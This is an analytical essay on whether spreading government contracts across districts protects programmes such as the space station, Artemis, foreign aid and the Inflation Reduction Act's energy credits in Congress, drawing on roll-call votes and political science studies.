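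Louis Stokes of Ohio, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, had made his support conditional on a change in the project's management, which came after the 1993 votes. GAO's *Space Station* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors with later updates, records that NASA replaced its three remaining main contracts with one. Boeing took charge and the other two companies worked under it. If separate contracts managed by separate centres had held the votes together, this should have been risky, but the margin in favour of the station grew.

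Russia also joined the project between the two votes. AIP listed the Russian agreement among the main reasons for the 1994 result, along with the redesign and cost-cutting. The agreement made the station part of foreign policy, which gave members with no suppliers in their districts a reason to support it. It also moved work out of the United States, since Russia would supply important modules and NASA agreed to pay the Russian space agency $400 million. We can't tell from the votes how much of the gain came from Russia's joining and how much from better management, because both changes happened in the same year.

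### The Super Collider vote a day later

On 24 June 1993, the day after the station survived by one vote, the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction south of Dallas. A year earlier, the Senate had supported the two projects by almost identical margins, 63 to 34 for the station and 62 to 32 for the collider.

The collider's supporters also advertised contracts in more than 40 states, but the laboratory, the tunnel and most of the permanent jobs were in Texas. The list of supporters in AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) reflects this. At least 28 of Texas's 30 members voted to keep the collider. Only about 18 of California's 52 did, though 33 had voted for the station the day before. Florida gave the collider about 10 of its 23 votes, and Louisiana, where General Dynamics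 was preparing to make the magnets, gave it five of seven.

In both projects, members from places with a large share of the work voted to protect it, while small orders scattered elsewhere seem to have won very little support. The station had an advantage because several big states had a large share of its work. California, Texas, Florida and Alabama together held 112 seats, roughly a quarter of the House. The collider could rely on one big state and a few smaller groups.

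The projects differed in other ways. Europe, Japan and Canada had committed to the station, while the US government never got the large contribution it had hoped Japan would make to the collider. NASA had already spent about $9 billion on the station, while about $2 billion had been spent on the collider. The White House campaigned much harder for the station, and the collider had lost its most powerful Texan supporter when President Bush left office.

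The order of the votes may have mattered too. After the station vote, congressional aides predicted that its narrow margin would make the collider's defeat more likely. A House Democratic leader thought new members needed to "symbolize their opposition to spending", and the collider was the next large science project available to cut. Congress cancelled it for good that October.

### The Moon programme in 2025

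Many of the station's contractors and partners later worked on Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Boeing builds the main stage of the Artemis rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and Lockheed Martin builds the Orion capsule. Northrop Grumman was making a module for Gateway, a small space station that was to orbit the Moon. Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also contributing to it.

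In 2025 the White House proposed ending Gateway, and ending SLS and Orion after the third Artemis mission. Tribou reported in the *Orlando Sentinel* that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing NASA, added about $10 billion for the agency to President Trump's tax and spending bill instead of waiting for the annual budget. The bill became law on 4 July 2025.

Spaceflight Now's *Republican-backed reconciliation bill passes, includes funding for ISS, Artemis programs* reports that the law gave SLS $4.1 billion, with at least $1.025 billion to be spent in each of four years, and Gateway $2.6 billion, with at least $750 million in each of three. NASA's human spaceflight centres received another $1 billion, of which the largest listed share, $300 million, went to Johnson in Houston. The law also set aside $85 million to move a space vehicle, and Cruz and the other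 Texas senator had been trying to bring the shuttle Discovery to Houston.

Cruz had a NASA centre in his state, authority over the agency and a bill his party was determined to pass. He did not need the support of a majority of districts with contracts. Alabama had a similar interest, because the Marshall centre in Huntsville manages SLS, as the Alabama Daily News noted. The final votes don't show how other members felt about the Moon programme, because the law also covered taxes and much else.

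### What NASA stopped in 2026

Less than a year later, NASA dropped a planned upgrade to SLS on 27 February 2026 and announced on 24 March that it would pause Gateway and build a base on the Moon's surface instead. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Interim Memorandum, NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) describes four systems whose contractors received stop-work orders.

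| System | Contractor | Earlier contract value ($ million) | Value when work stopped ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New upper stage for SLS | Boeing | 962 | almost 2,000 |
| Adapter for that stage | Dynetics | 131 | 353 |
| Second launch tower | Bechtel | 383 | almost 1,600 |
| HALO, a living module for Gateway | Northrop Grumman | 1,300 | 1,900 |

Congress had ordered the upper stage in 2015. If contracts protect projects, $5.9 billion in contracts should have protected these four. Contractors complained that NASA was abandoning nearly finished hardware, according to Ars Technica's *13 years and $500 million for a stage adapter?* (2026). The auditors' projections made it hard to believe that the hardware was nearly finished. The auditors expected that Northrop Grumman would not deliver its module until July 2031, six years late, and subcontractors had found corrosion throughout the module's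 structure. NASA had rated both Boeing's and Dynetics' recent work "unsatisfactory".

Cruz's committee largely accepted dropping the SLS upgrade. On 4 March, a week after the announcement, it unanimously approved a NASA bill that also authorised a permanent Moon base (Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*). Starlust's *Breaking down the NASA Authorization Act of 2026* describes the bill as confirming the end of the upper stage. Some House members questioned the decision on Gateway in April, but Northrop Grumman received the stop-work order that same month.

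The legislators had not lost much, because Boeing still had the main stage of SLS to build and Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, planned to spend $20 billion on the Moon base over seven years. As with Britain's TRUTHS satellite, the prospect of other work made the cancellations easier to accept.

In its 2027 budget request, the White House no longer tried to end SLS and asked for 14% more for it, while proposing to cut NASA's science by 46%, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). It asked for 14% less for Orion. The request also used the $750 million that Cruz had protected for Gateway in 2027 through the 2025 law, but NASA planned to turn the Gateway programme into the foundation for a Moon base instead of building the space station.

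### The partners' hardware

NASA quickly found new uses for the American parts of Gateway. It assigned the power and propulsion unit to a nuclear-powered spacecraft that it hopes to send to Mars in 2028. In August it announced that Northrop Grumman would turn technology from its module into three demonstration missions on the lunar surface, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026). The announcement came about four months after the company received a stop-work order.

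Canada had to wait longer. It was contributing Canadarm3, a robotic arm designed to maintain Gateway. MDA Space, which makes the arm, began adapting the technology to move cargo at a lunar base (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Роботизированная рука Canadarm3 не полетит на окололунную станцию Gateway*). In November the Canadian government was still deciding what to do with a $1.68 billion stake in the arm and Gateway (Boucher, 2026, *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future*).

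Workers at MDA can put pressure on the Canadian government, but the United States stopped Gateway. Contracts create defenders only in the country that awards them, so they may keep a smaller partner in a project, but they don't give that partner any votes in the largest partner's legislature.

Europe had two modules under construction for Gateway, and European firms had also built the structure of Northrop Grumman's module. In June, ESA planned to continue its own Gateway work even though NASA had stopped, according to Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026). Unfinished contracts may be part of the reason, but ESA may also hope to reuse the modules elsewhere. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, drew a lesson about relying on NASA and said Europe had to choose whether to "pilot" or be "merely passengers" (Jones (2026), in *ESA chief calls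 for greater European space autonomy*).

Two other contributions have done better. NASA still plans to use Japan's pressurised rover, in which astronauts can live for up to 28 days, because a base on the surface needs one at least as much as Gateway did. Every Orion capsule flies with a European service module, which Airbus assembles in Bremen. The module supplies the crew's air, water and power, so NASA cannot launch astronauts on Orion without it. As long as senators from Texas and Alabama keep SLS and Orion going, they also protect the factory in Bremen.

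## Do legislators vote for programmes that spend money in their districts?

Legislators often support programmes that spend money in their districts. In June 1993, for example, House members from four states that had much of the space station's work saved it, while most other members voted to end it. It is much harder to show that the money is the reason for such support.

### Why contracts and support go together

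Contracts go to places that can do the work, such as rocket contracts to a city with rocket engineers, and voters there were probably already electing people who like spaceflight before the latest contract arrived. Suppose 100 districts have an aerospace industry and 300 do not. Members from the aerospace districts support a space bill 80% of the time, members from the other districts support it 40% of the time, and contracts don't change anyone's vote. The space agency places contracts in 80 of the aerospace districts and 60 of the others.

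| Districts | Number | Members who vote for the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, with a contract | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Aerospace, no contract | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other, with a contract | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Other, no contract | 240 | 96 (40%) |
| All with a contract | 140 | 88 (63%) |
| All without a contract | 260 | 112 (43%) |

In this invented case, members with contracts in their districts are 20 percentage points more likely to support the bill, although the contracts had no effect. A researcher who knows which districts have the industry can avoid attributing the difference to the contracts by comparing members whose districts all have the industry or all lack it. Real districts differ in many more ways, and nobody has data on all of them.

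Local opinion is one of these differences. Bartels found in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* that House votes on the defence budget in President Reagan's first year followed constituents' views on defence spending during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, about 10%, to the Pentagon's budget for 1982. People near a shipyard may want a bigger navy because of their jobs, or because they come from naval families and would want one anyway.

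Legislators' votes can also affect where agencies spend money. Kasdin and Lin (2019), in *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*, found that federal agencies began giving larger contracts to Democratic districts after the Democrats won control of Congress in 2006. Agencies whose programmes had scored badly in the Bush administration's reviews did this more than the others, perhaps because they had more to fear from a hostile Congress.

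Presidents influence the pattern too. *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2009) found that districts represented by the president's party receive more federal money. Bloomberg Law's *Canceled Federal Contract Work Falls Mostly on Blue Districts* (October 2025) reported that Democratic districts accounted for $17.5 billion of the $21.1 billion in contract work that the Trump administration had cancelled. The administration may have been cutting kinds of work that happen to be in Democratic cities. Either way, legislators who support the administration now have a larger share of the remaining contracts in their districts, and a careless researcher could conclude that the contracts had won their support.

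A simple comparison can also understate what contracts achieve. If an agency gives them to undecided members, support will look lukewarm in the districts that have contracts. Stratmann and Wojnilower found little sign of this targeting in federal grants from 2009 and 2010, which seemed to be aimed at winning elections rather than legislators' votes.

### A fairer comparison

The cleanest test would be for an agency to choose contract winners by lottery from equally capable firms, so that researchers could compare how the winners' and losers' representatives voted before and after. No agency is likely to agree to this, but a close competition for a large contract is a similar test. If one of two nearly equal bids wins, the two bidders' districts probably had similar industries and politics beforehand.

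Such a study would need data on where subcontractors did the work as well as where the main contractor has its offices. It would also need repeated votes on the programme itself, because a vote on a large spending bill also reflects the bill's other contents. Few programmes get such votes, and most studies instead compare different members at one point in time, adjusting for party, ideology and local conditions.

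### Five House votes on space

Machay and Steinberg (2020), in *NASA Funding in Congress*, looked at about 25 years of space legislation. Only ten bills had a recorded vote, and five of those passed almost unanimously. For the other five, they estimated how a member's chance of voting yes varied with NASA's spending on contractors in the member's state, controlling for party, age, sex, technical education and local economic conditions.

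| Bill | Did it authorise NASA spending? | Yes–no | Change in support for each extra $10 per head of contracts | Change in support if the member was a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1992 budget year | Yes | 361–36 | +1 point, possibly chance | −7 points |
| NASA, 2000 budget year | Yes | 259–168 | +3 points | −69 points |
| Commercial launches, 2004 | No | 269–120 | None | −62 points |
| NASA, 2010 | Yes | 304–118 | +3 points | +9 points |
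| Commercial launches, 2015 | No | 284–133 | None | −75 points |

Contracts predicted support only for bills on NASA's funding. This is some evidence that the contracts mattered, because general enthusiasm for space should also have increased support for the commercial launch bills. Members from states with a NASA centre do seem to have had that enthusiasm, since they were 6 to 8 points more likely to support the two commercial bills, which gave the centres nothing.

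Party predicted votes far better than contracts did in three of the five votes. In the vote on the 2000 budget, a state would have needed about $230 per head in contracts to offset the effect of a legislator being a Democrat, and no state received more than $181. The 2010 result is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical model was right 72.5% of the time, while guessing that every member would vote yes would have been right 72.0% of the time.

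The contract figures are for whole states, so they can't show whether members with contractors in their own districts voted differently from others in the same state. A member from a farming district in California has the same figure as one whose constituents build satellites. Around 400 members voted each time, but there were at most 50 different values for contracts, so the data provide much less evidence about the effect of contracts than separate figures for each district would. NASA also records the money in the contractor's state, even if the work takes place elsewhere.

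A House district had about 710,000 residents in 2010, so an extra $10 per resident would cost $7.1 million a year. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that this spending would raise the chance that the district's member votes yes by 3 percentage points. One additional expected vote would cost about $240 million a year, more than the whole American contribution to ITER in 2025.

Machay and Steinberg's own estimate gives little reason to follow their suggestion that NASA spread its work across more of the country. House seats are roughly proportional to population, so if NASA moved $10 million of work from Texas to Ohio, it would lose about as much support in Texas as it gained in Ohio.

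### Contracts for foreign aid

In both foreign aid and international science projects, much of the benefit goes abroad while some of the contracts stay at home. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) told Congress in the 1990s that it brought direct economic benefits to almost every state. The agency had been tracking its contracts by congressional district since the 1970s.

*Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics* (Fleck and Kilby, 2001) compared more than 3,000 USAID contracts with votes in the House elected in 1994. At first sight, the contracts seemed very effective at winning votes for aid. Democrats were five times as likely as Republicans to vote for aid, and their districts received twice as much of USAID's spending. Republicans on the subcommittee that funded aid were three times as likely to support it as other Republicans, and their districts received three times as much.

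Nearly all of this disappeared when Fleck and Kilby accounted for party, ideology and district characteristics. They found that contracts had no substantial effect on votes. USAID also didn't appear to favour legislators who supported it or were undecided when awarding contracts, once the analysis accounted for where qualified contractors were.

Republicans from the Washington area were the exception. Their districts received a lot of aid money, and they voted for aid much more often than typical Republicans. Perhaps contracts win votes when there are enough of them in one place. But many federal employees live around Washington, and their representatives might have supported aid without any contracts.

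Adjusting for ideology could hide a real effect, because researchers usually estimate a member's ideology from other votes. If years of federal contracts have made a member more supportive of government spending in general, those votes will reflect that change, and the adjustment will remove part of the contracts' effect. This is unlikely to account for the whole result, since a member's party and general outlook have many causes besides contracts.

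Doeun Kim found more recently that members whose districts received more aid awards sponsored or co-sponsored more pro-aid bills between 2009 and 2018. Both results can be right, because adding a name to a bill is much easier for a member than opposing the party on a close vote. Kim also argues that aid contractors lobby legislators by telling them how their districts benefit, which would help when contracts otherwise go unnoticed. The link between awards and sponsorship is still a correlation, and the best-qualified contractors may have been in districts whose members already favoured aid.

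### Weapons and economic dependence

Military contracts are much larger than NASA's or USAID's, so any effect on votes should be easier to find. A common belief, stated by the Cato Institute, is that the main contractors spread subcontracts around to strengthen political support for a weapon. Kenneth Mayer tested this kind of claim with district-level data on subcontracts. According to his publisher, he concluded that the accepted beliefs are "oversimplified and mostly wrong".

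Part of the disagreement is about what a local contract would be expected to make a legislator do. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* (Ray, 1981) distinguishes defending a local contract from supporting military spending in general. Robert Leggett, a California Democrat, was among the Armed Services Committee members keenest to cut the military budget, yet he lobbied hard for a naval shipyard and an air base at home. He said he would not end a submarine contract that employed 8,000 people in his district.

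Leggett would be evidence against the influence of contracts in a study of general defence votes, but evidence for it in a case study of the shipyard. Ray notes that senators from states with a lot of defence work were only slightly more hawkish than others, and that party and ideology may have mattered more. A legislator with a supplier in their district might similarly defend an order for an ITER magnet while caring little about the rest of the reactor. Congress did something like this in 2026, when it paid for American parts but sent the ITER Organization no cash.

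Political scientist Rebecca Thorpe thinks most statistical studies missed the effect of local spending on legislators' votes because they treated a defence dollar as equally important everywhere. In a University of Washington interview, *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State* (2014), she argued that places with less diverse economies rely much more on the money. If a plant closes in Los Angeles, its engineers can look for work nearby, but in a small town they may have to move.

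Thorpe located the facilities of major defence companies and gave more weight to those in thinly populated districts, where the economy was likely to be less diverse. She compared this measure with members' votes over three Congresses, a total of 1,305 observations, and scored each member's support for defence from 0 to 1. In May 1993, for example, a member who voted against cutting $1.2 billion from a military spending bill counted as supporting defence (her *Appendix 5.2. House Roll-Call Votes* lists the votes). Thorpe found that members from districts more dependent on the defence industry supported military spending more strongly.

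The number of facilities in a district can be a poor guide to its economic dependence. The average district had two, but Thorpe's list of dependent districts for 2005 and 2006, in *Appendix 6.2. Economically reliant districts*, includes South Dakota with two and Wyoming with three, as well as a district in northern Alabama with 17.

Population density is only a rough measure of dependence, though. Rural districts also tend to be more conservative, and their voters may favour a strong military for other reasons. Thorpe controls for party, ideology and the number of military personnel in the district, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Party differences in her data are still very large, with an average defence score of 0.88 for Republicans and 0.41 for Democrats, according to Thorpe's *Appendix 5.1. Descriptive statistics*.

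Contracts may have influenced the parties themselves over a longer period. In *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, Thorpe (2016) notes that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans in the 1950s, and that the reverse was true by the 1980s. By then the South, which received a disproportionate share of defence contracts, was becoming Republican, and the Democrats' core areas in the Midwest and Northeast had lost defence work. A study that adjusts for party will miss any influence of this kind. But the South changed parties for many reasons that had little to do with contracts, and it is hard to say how much of the reversal contracts caused.

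Subcontracts make all of these estimates less certain. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2025), in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, found that subcontracts move a substantial share of defence money out of the main contractor's region. The Independent Institute, summarising a book to which Mayer contributed, says members of Congress have much more influence over who gets subcontracts than over the choice of main contractor. If so, some subcontracts go to a district because its representative already supports the weapon.

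### Whether voters notice

A contract gives a legislator an electoral reason to support a programme only if constituents reward the legislator for it. When Levitt and Snyder studied this question, the evidence that constituents did so was extremely weak, probably because members who expect a hard election work hardest to bring money home. Spending is then highest where the incumbent is weakest, so it appears not to win votes.

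To get around this, they used federal spending in the rest of the state to predict spending in a member's district. Governors and senators bring money to many districts at once, so spending tends to rise and fall together across a state, whether or not a particular House member is at risk of losing their seat. They compared election results with the predicted spending and estimated that an extra $100 per head gained a member up to 2% of the vote. Transfer payments, such as pensions, had no effect.

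The method assumes that money spent elsewhere in the state affects a member's election only through spending in the member's own district. It could overstate the effect if voters commute to a factory across the district line and credit their own representative for it. Even if the published figure is right, gaining 2% of the vote would have taken about $57 million in spending in an average district of the early 1990s, and very few suppliers to a science project receive that much.

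Kasdin and Lin also assume, without testing it, that a contract must be large enough for someone to notice. They give the example of Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, who in 2011 issued a press release about a $670,000 military order for a local forklift maker, which was supporting almost 40 jobs. The American companies that supplied ITER each received an average of about $75,000 a year. Some of those orders may have been worth a press release, but most were probably too small.

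In *Foreign Policy as Pork-barrel Spending*, Heinrich and Peterson (2020) ran an experiment on how Americans respond when they hear where foreign aid money is spent. They randomly varied the details of a spending announcement, telling some respondents that the money went to firms in the nearest large city in their state and others that it went to a city elsewhere in the country. People were more willing to increase aid, and more opposed to cutting it, when the money was local. They also felt warmer towards a senator who had tried to secure local money, even one who had tried to stop a cut and failed.

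Because respondents read randomly assigned versions, existing industry and political views can't explain these differences. The experiment measured opinions rather than votes in Congress, and every respondent had just read about the spending. Outside a survey, few people would know that a local firm had an aid contract. This could explain why Heinrich and Peterson found an effect on voters while Fleck and Kilby found almost none on legislators.

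### When a contract could change a vote

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they covered different situations. Contracts affected votes most clearly when the vote concerned the programme's money and when the legislator's district relied heavily on the work. Contracts should also matter more where party discipline is loose, since they can do little to sway a member whose vote is already certain.

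In Machay and Steinberg's model, each additional dollar of contracts per head raises a member's chance of voting yes by roughly *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the member's chance without extra contracts and *b* measures the strength of the effect. They estimated *b* at 0.013 for the vote on NASA's 2000 budget.

| Member's chance of voting yes anyway | Added by $10 more per head in contracts |
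|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 points |
| 80% | 2.1 points |
| 95% | 0.6 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points |

In the model, the same contract affects an undecided member's vote about five times as much as the vote of a member who is 95% certain. This difference follows from the model's form and is not a separate finding. The evidence for it from the votes is mixed, because contracts predicted support for the 2000 budget even though that vote was among the most partisan of the five.

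A member may also vote against a programme without losing the district's contract. A 1998 transport bill passed the House with 337 votes and funded projects in 357 districts (Martin 2017, *Dividing the Dollar With Formulas*), so at least 20 districts received money although their representatives hadn't voted for the bill. When a programme is certain to survive, members from its suppliers' districts can oppose it to please their party or look careful with money. Contracts might matter more in a close vote, but close votes on a single programme are rare.

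### A few large contracts or many small ones

Suppose a project has $100 million a year to spend in the United States. It could spend $250,000 in each of 400 districts, or $10 million in each of ten. If support rises by the same amount with each extra dollar per head, as in the NASA estimate, both plans gain the same support, a little under half a vote on average. The choice depends on whether small contracts win as much support per dollar as large ones.

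The evidence suggests that small orders are less likely than large ones to influence a legislator's vote. A $250,000 order may go unnoticed, and hardly any district would depend on it. A $10 million order in a place with few other employers could matter a great deal to its representative. Defence contracts are very unevenly spread. In Thorpe's *Appendix 6.1. Descriptive statistics*, the median district has no main contracts and one subcontract, while one district has 862 contracts. If legislators respond mainly to large amounts, a map with a dot in almost every state is weak evidence of support for a programme.

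Ten committed members could protect a programme if some of them sit on the right committee, even though they can't win a vote of the whole House. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, notes that four congressional committees can add, cut or restrict military programmes before the full House or Senate votes. He describes how Silvestre Reyes, a Texas Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, added a $2.6 million contract for a company with a branch in his district to a $461 billion defence bill. Members' votes on the whole bill wouldn't show whether they supported that contract.

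Studies of floor votes could miss much of the influence that contracts have. Machay and Steinberg note that most of the work on NASA bills takes place in the space subcommittees, where members from states with large aerospace industries hold a disproportionate number of seats. Those seats may help bring contracts to their states, or members may seek the seats to protect contracts they already have. Berry and colleagues found no evidence that committee leaders systematically secure more federal money for their districts. A powerful committee member can also move money away from a programme, as Lamar Alexander tried to do with ITER.

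## Why did widely spread spending fail to protect US clean energy and foreign aid?

ITER's American contracts, worth about $1.4 billion by the end of 2023, may be too small to show whether local spending can protect a programme. The United States provided two much larger tests in 2025, when Congress cut back the clean energy tax credits in President Biden's 2022 Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) and the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Supporters of both programmes had hoped that firms and farmers in Republican areas would defend them if the government changed.

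Neither programme involved a treaty or foreign partners' hardware, so these cases test only part of what might keep countries in a multinational project. But an American contribution to a joint facility depends on the same Congress and White House.

### Who defended the tax credits

Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q4 2024 Update* counts $289 billion of spending between July 2022 and the end of 2024 on facilities that make or use clean technology, such as battery factories and solar farms. Districts that Republicans held in the new Congress received $223 billion, or 77%, an average of about $1 billion per district. Companies would have built some of these facilities without the IRA, but the law made most of them more profitable.

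Many observers expected this money to protect the law. In February 2025 a vice president at the consulting firm Capstone predicted that most of the credits would be safe because they benefited Republican districts (Semafor, *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test*). *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might resist a large-scale repeal, based on investment in their districts, the competitiveness of their seats and their environmental records. Republicans had won only 220 of the 435 seats, so a few defectors could have stopped a bill.

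In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chairman of the House tax committee that ending energy tax credits early would jeopardise projects that companies had planned around the credits. Their opposition shrank as the votes approached.

| Date in 2025 | What House Republicans did | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Signed the letter defending the credits | 21 |
| 14 May | Issued a statement reaffirming their support | 14 |
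| 22 May | Of those 14, voted against the House bill, which passed 215–214 | 0 |
| 6 June | Signed a letter asking the Senate to soften the cuts | 12 |
| 3 July | Of those 12, voted against the final bill, which passed 218–214 | 1 |

All 21 signers of the March letter voted for the final bill, according to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025). The Eno Center for Transportation's *House Passes $3.4T Budget Reconciliation Bill, POTUS to Sign Tomorrow* lists Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania as the only Republicans who voted against it. Fitzpatrick was on the list of 32 because of his environmental record, though his district had received none of the investment that Mihan and Fankhauser counted. He attributed his vote mainly to the bill's cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

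Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment were no more likely than others to defend the credits. Two of the top 25, by Mihan and Fankhauser's count, signed the March letter. Another count would add a third, Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district has a large Hyundai car plant. Of all 220 Republicans, 21 signed, so two or three of the 25 would be expected by chance.

Eleven of the 25 represented Texas districts where companies had announced about $83 billion of eligible projects. None of them signed. All of the state's House Republicans voted for the final bill, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Republicans vote to send GOP’s tax and spending megabill* (2025). Many of the members who signed held competitive seats elsewhere and may have wanted to look moderate.

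### Why party leaders could ignore them

The tax credits were a small part of a bill that also covered income tax, border security, defence and Medicaid. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who had signed both the March letter and the May statement, told The New Republic that he "had to weigh the bill in its entirety" and wanted individual tax rates to become permanent.

Suppose a member in Bacon's position rates the bill at 10 with the credits, 7 without them, and no bill at 0. The numbers are invented, but the order seems right for most of the signers. Such a member will complain about losing 3 points but won't give up the other 7 by defeating the bill. Party leaders who know this can cut the credits and still count on the vote, even when a single defection would defeat the bill, as it would have in May.

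The opponents of the credits bargained much harder. In May, 38 House Republicans called for full repeal in a letter, blaming "parochial interests" for undermining the president. Four hardliners then blocked the bill in the House Budget Committee on a Friday, negotiated deeper cuts, and let it through that Sunday, Utility Dive reported. Their threat to stop the bill was believable because they had defied their leaders over spending before. One of them, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, had six IRA-backed projects in his district with 1,933 promised jobs, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Another, Andrew Clyde, tried a year later to cut the office that pays for ITER.

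Before the final vote, President Trump pressed the remaining holdouts in phone calls and Oval Office meetings. Mihan and Fankhauser had warned that party leaders might force members to vote for repeal, even those who had signed a letter. A Republican in a safe seat had more to fear from a primary challenger backed by Trump than from an angry factory owner.

A separate vote on the credits would not necessarily have gone better. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, proposed an amendment to keep a credit for builders of energy-efficient homes. It failed 49 to 51, according to her office's *Summary of Select Clean Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill*. The Senate had 47 Democrats and allied independents, so at least two Republicans must have supported it. The amendment lost even though home builders work in every state, but senators voted on it under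 the same party pressure as on the rest of the bill.

### Which credits survived

The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) compares what Congress would have saved by repealing each credit with what the 2025 law was expected to save. The figures cover the budget years 2026 to 2033.

| Tax credit | Saving from full repeal, 2023 estimate ($ billion) | Saving from the 2025 law ($ billion) |
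|---|---|---|
| Power plants begun before 2025 | 105.9 | 0 |
| Newer power plants | 115.7 | 152.2 |
| Making clean energy parts | 100.8 | 48.8 |
| Existing nuclear plants | 24.9 | 0 |
| Carbon capture | 27.6 | −10.9 |

The estimates date from different years, so a partial cut to the credits for newer power plants can appear to save more than full repeal. The negative figure means Congress made the carbon capture credit more generous. Most of the cuts for power plants fell on wind and solar. To qualify, wind and solar projects must start construction before 5 July 2026 or produce electricity before 2028, while nuclear, geothermal and other sources have until the 2030s. Congress also repealed three credits for electric vehicles.

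Industrial support helped at least one of the tax credits survive. Inside Climate News reported that House leaders won over some of the March signers by keeping the biofuel credits. The final law extended the clean fuel credit to 2029. Farmers and ethanol producers have defended such subsidies for decades, and Bacon mentioned the biofuel and nuclear provisions when he explained his vote. Oil companies and ethanol producers supported the carbon capture credit, which they would use. Congress even made producers of coal for steelmaking eligible for the credit for clean energy parts.

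The number of workers doesn't explain which industries did well. Nuclear power employs more than 70,000 people, according to C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), while the American solar industry employs several times as many and lost much more. Republicans generally liked nuclear power and Trump had attacked wind farms for years, so the industries that survived were also the ones the party preferred, which made their lobbyists' job easier.

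Defenders of the IRA's strategy can reply that local spending helped part of the act survive. In their June letter to the Senate, the 12 House Republicans said they were proud to have helped prevent full repeal. They asked the Senate to set a deadline based on when construction starts and to let companies keep selling their credits. The final law did both, at least in part. Four Republican senators had also raised concerns about the House version, and the Senate would have had less reason to change it if nobody had objected.

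By the table's estimates, the law removed about half of what full repeal would have saved. But much of what survived was for power plants already under construction before 2025. Excluding those plants, the law removed about 70%. The Senate's 2014 plan for ITER similarly set aside money for signed contracts while ending the rest of the funding. Local spending may do more to protect work in progress than to keep a programme going.

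Companies couldn't fully rely on the compromise either. Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten the test for when a wind or solar project counts as started, and the Treasury did so in August without another vote in Congress.

### Noticing the factory but not the law

The IRA's drafters expected voters to notice the new projects and reward the politicians behind them. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 Americans in three rounds during 2024 and measured how far each person lived from new projects. The 20% of respondents living nearest to a new factory were about 6 percentage points more likely to have noticed a clean energy project than the 20% living farthest away in the same state. But they were no more likely to say Biden was responsible for such investments.

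Two of the surveys, with 3,034 people, asked who had brought clean energy investment to the respondent's state. Governors came first, with 49% calling them "extremely" or "very" responsible, against 41% for Biden, according to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. Even Democrats put their governors slightly ahead. The wording may have favoured governors because it asked about the state.

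Statements by politicians and companies may explain part of this. Gazmararian and colleagues collected statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on more of them than the Biden administration did, by 17 percentage points, and Republican governors never credited Biden. Companies thanked governors and local officials more often than the president, perhaps because they needed state and local permits and didn't want to seem partisan.

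The investments had little effect on how people voted. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares changes in presidential, congressional and governors' votes between counties where the IRA attracted private investment and similar counties that had none. It finds no consistent reward or punishment from voters in 2024. A study for the Center for American Progress, reported by The American Prospect, found that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, gained only 0.028 percentage points for each new project in a county.

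These results are about voters, but a programme can survive without their gratitude if its suppliers lobby well. Gazmararian and his colleagues think businesses are more likely than voters to defend such policies because businesses know which laws affect them. Suppliers to a joint science project should also find it easier to recognise where their support comes from. A company that receives an order from US ITER knows who the customer is, whereas a battery maker builds a factory with its own money and later pays less tax. But the supplier's employees and neighbours may be as unaware of ITER's role as a battery plant's neighbours are of the tax break.

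### Jobs that had not arrived

When Congress voted, companies had yet to spend most of the promised money. According to Clean Investment Monitor, at the end of 2024 they still had $524 billion to spend on projects they had announced or begun, so they had spent little more than a third of the total. Latitude Media's *Here’s where clean manufacturing dollars are getting spent post-IRA* notes that in the 36th district of Texas, companies had spent only 4% of a planned $16.5 billion. People who would be hired later don't lobby for a project, because they don't yet know they will work on it.

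In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd report that local leaders near two large battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky were enthusiastic about the jobs but mostly credited state governments for them. Many assumed the plants would go ahead even if Congress cut the federal incentives, because the companies had already invested so much. The leaders wanted public money for their own plant and had little interest in defending subsidies for the industry.

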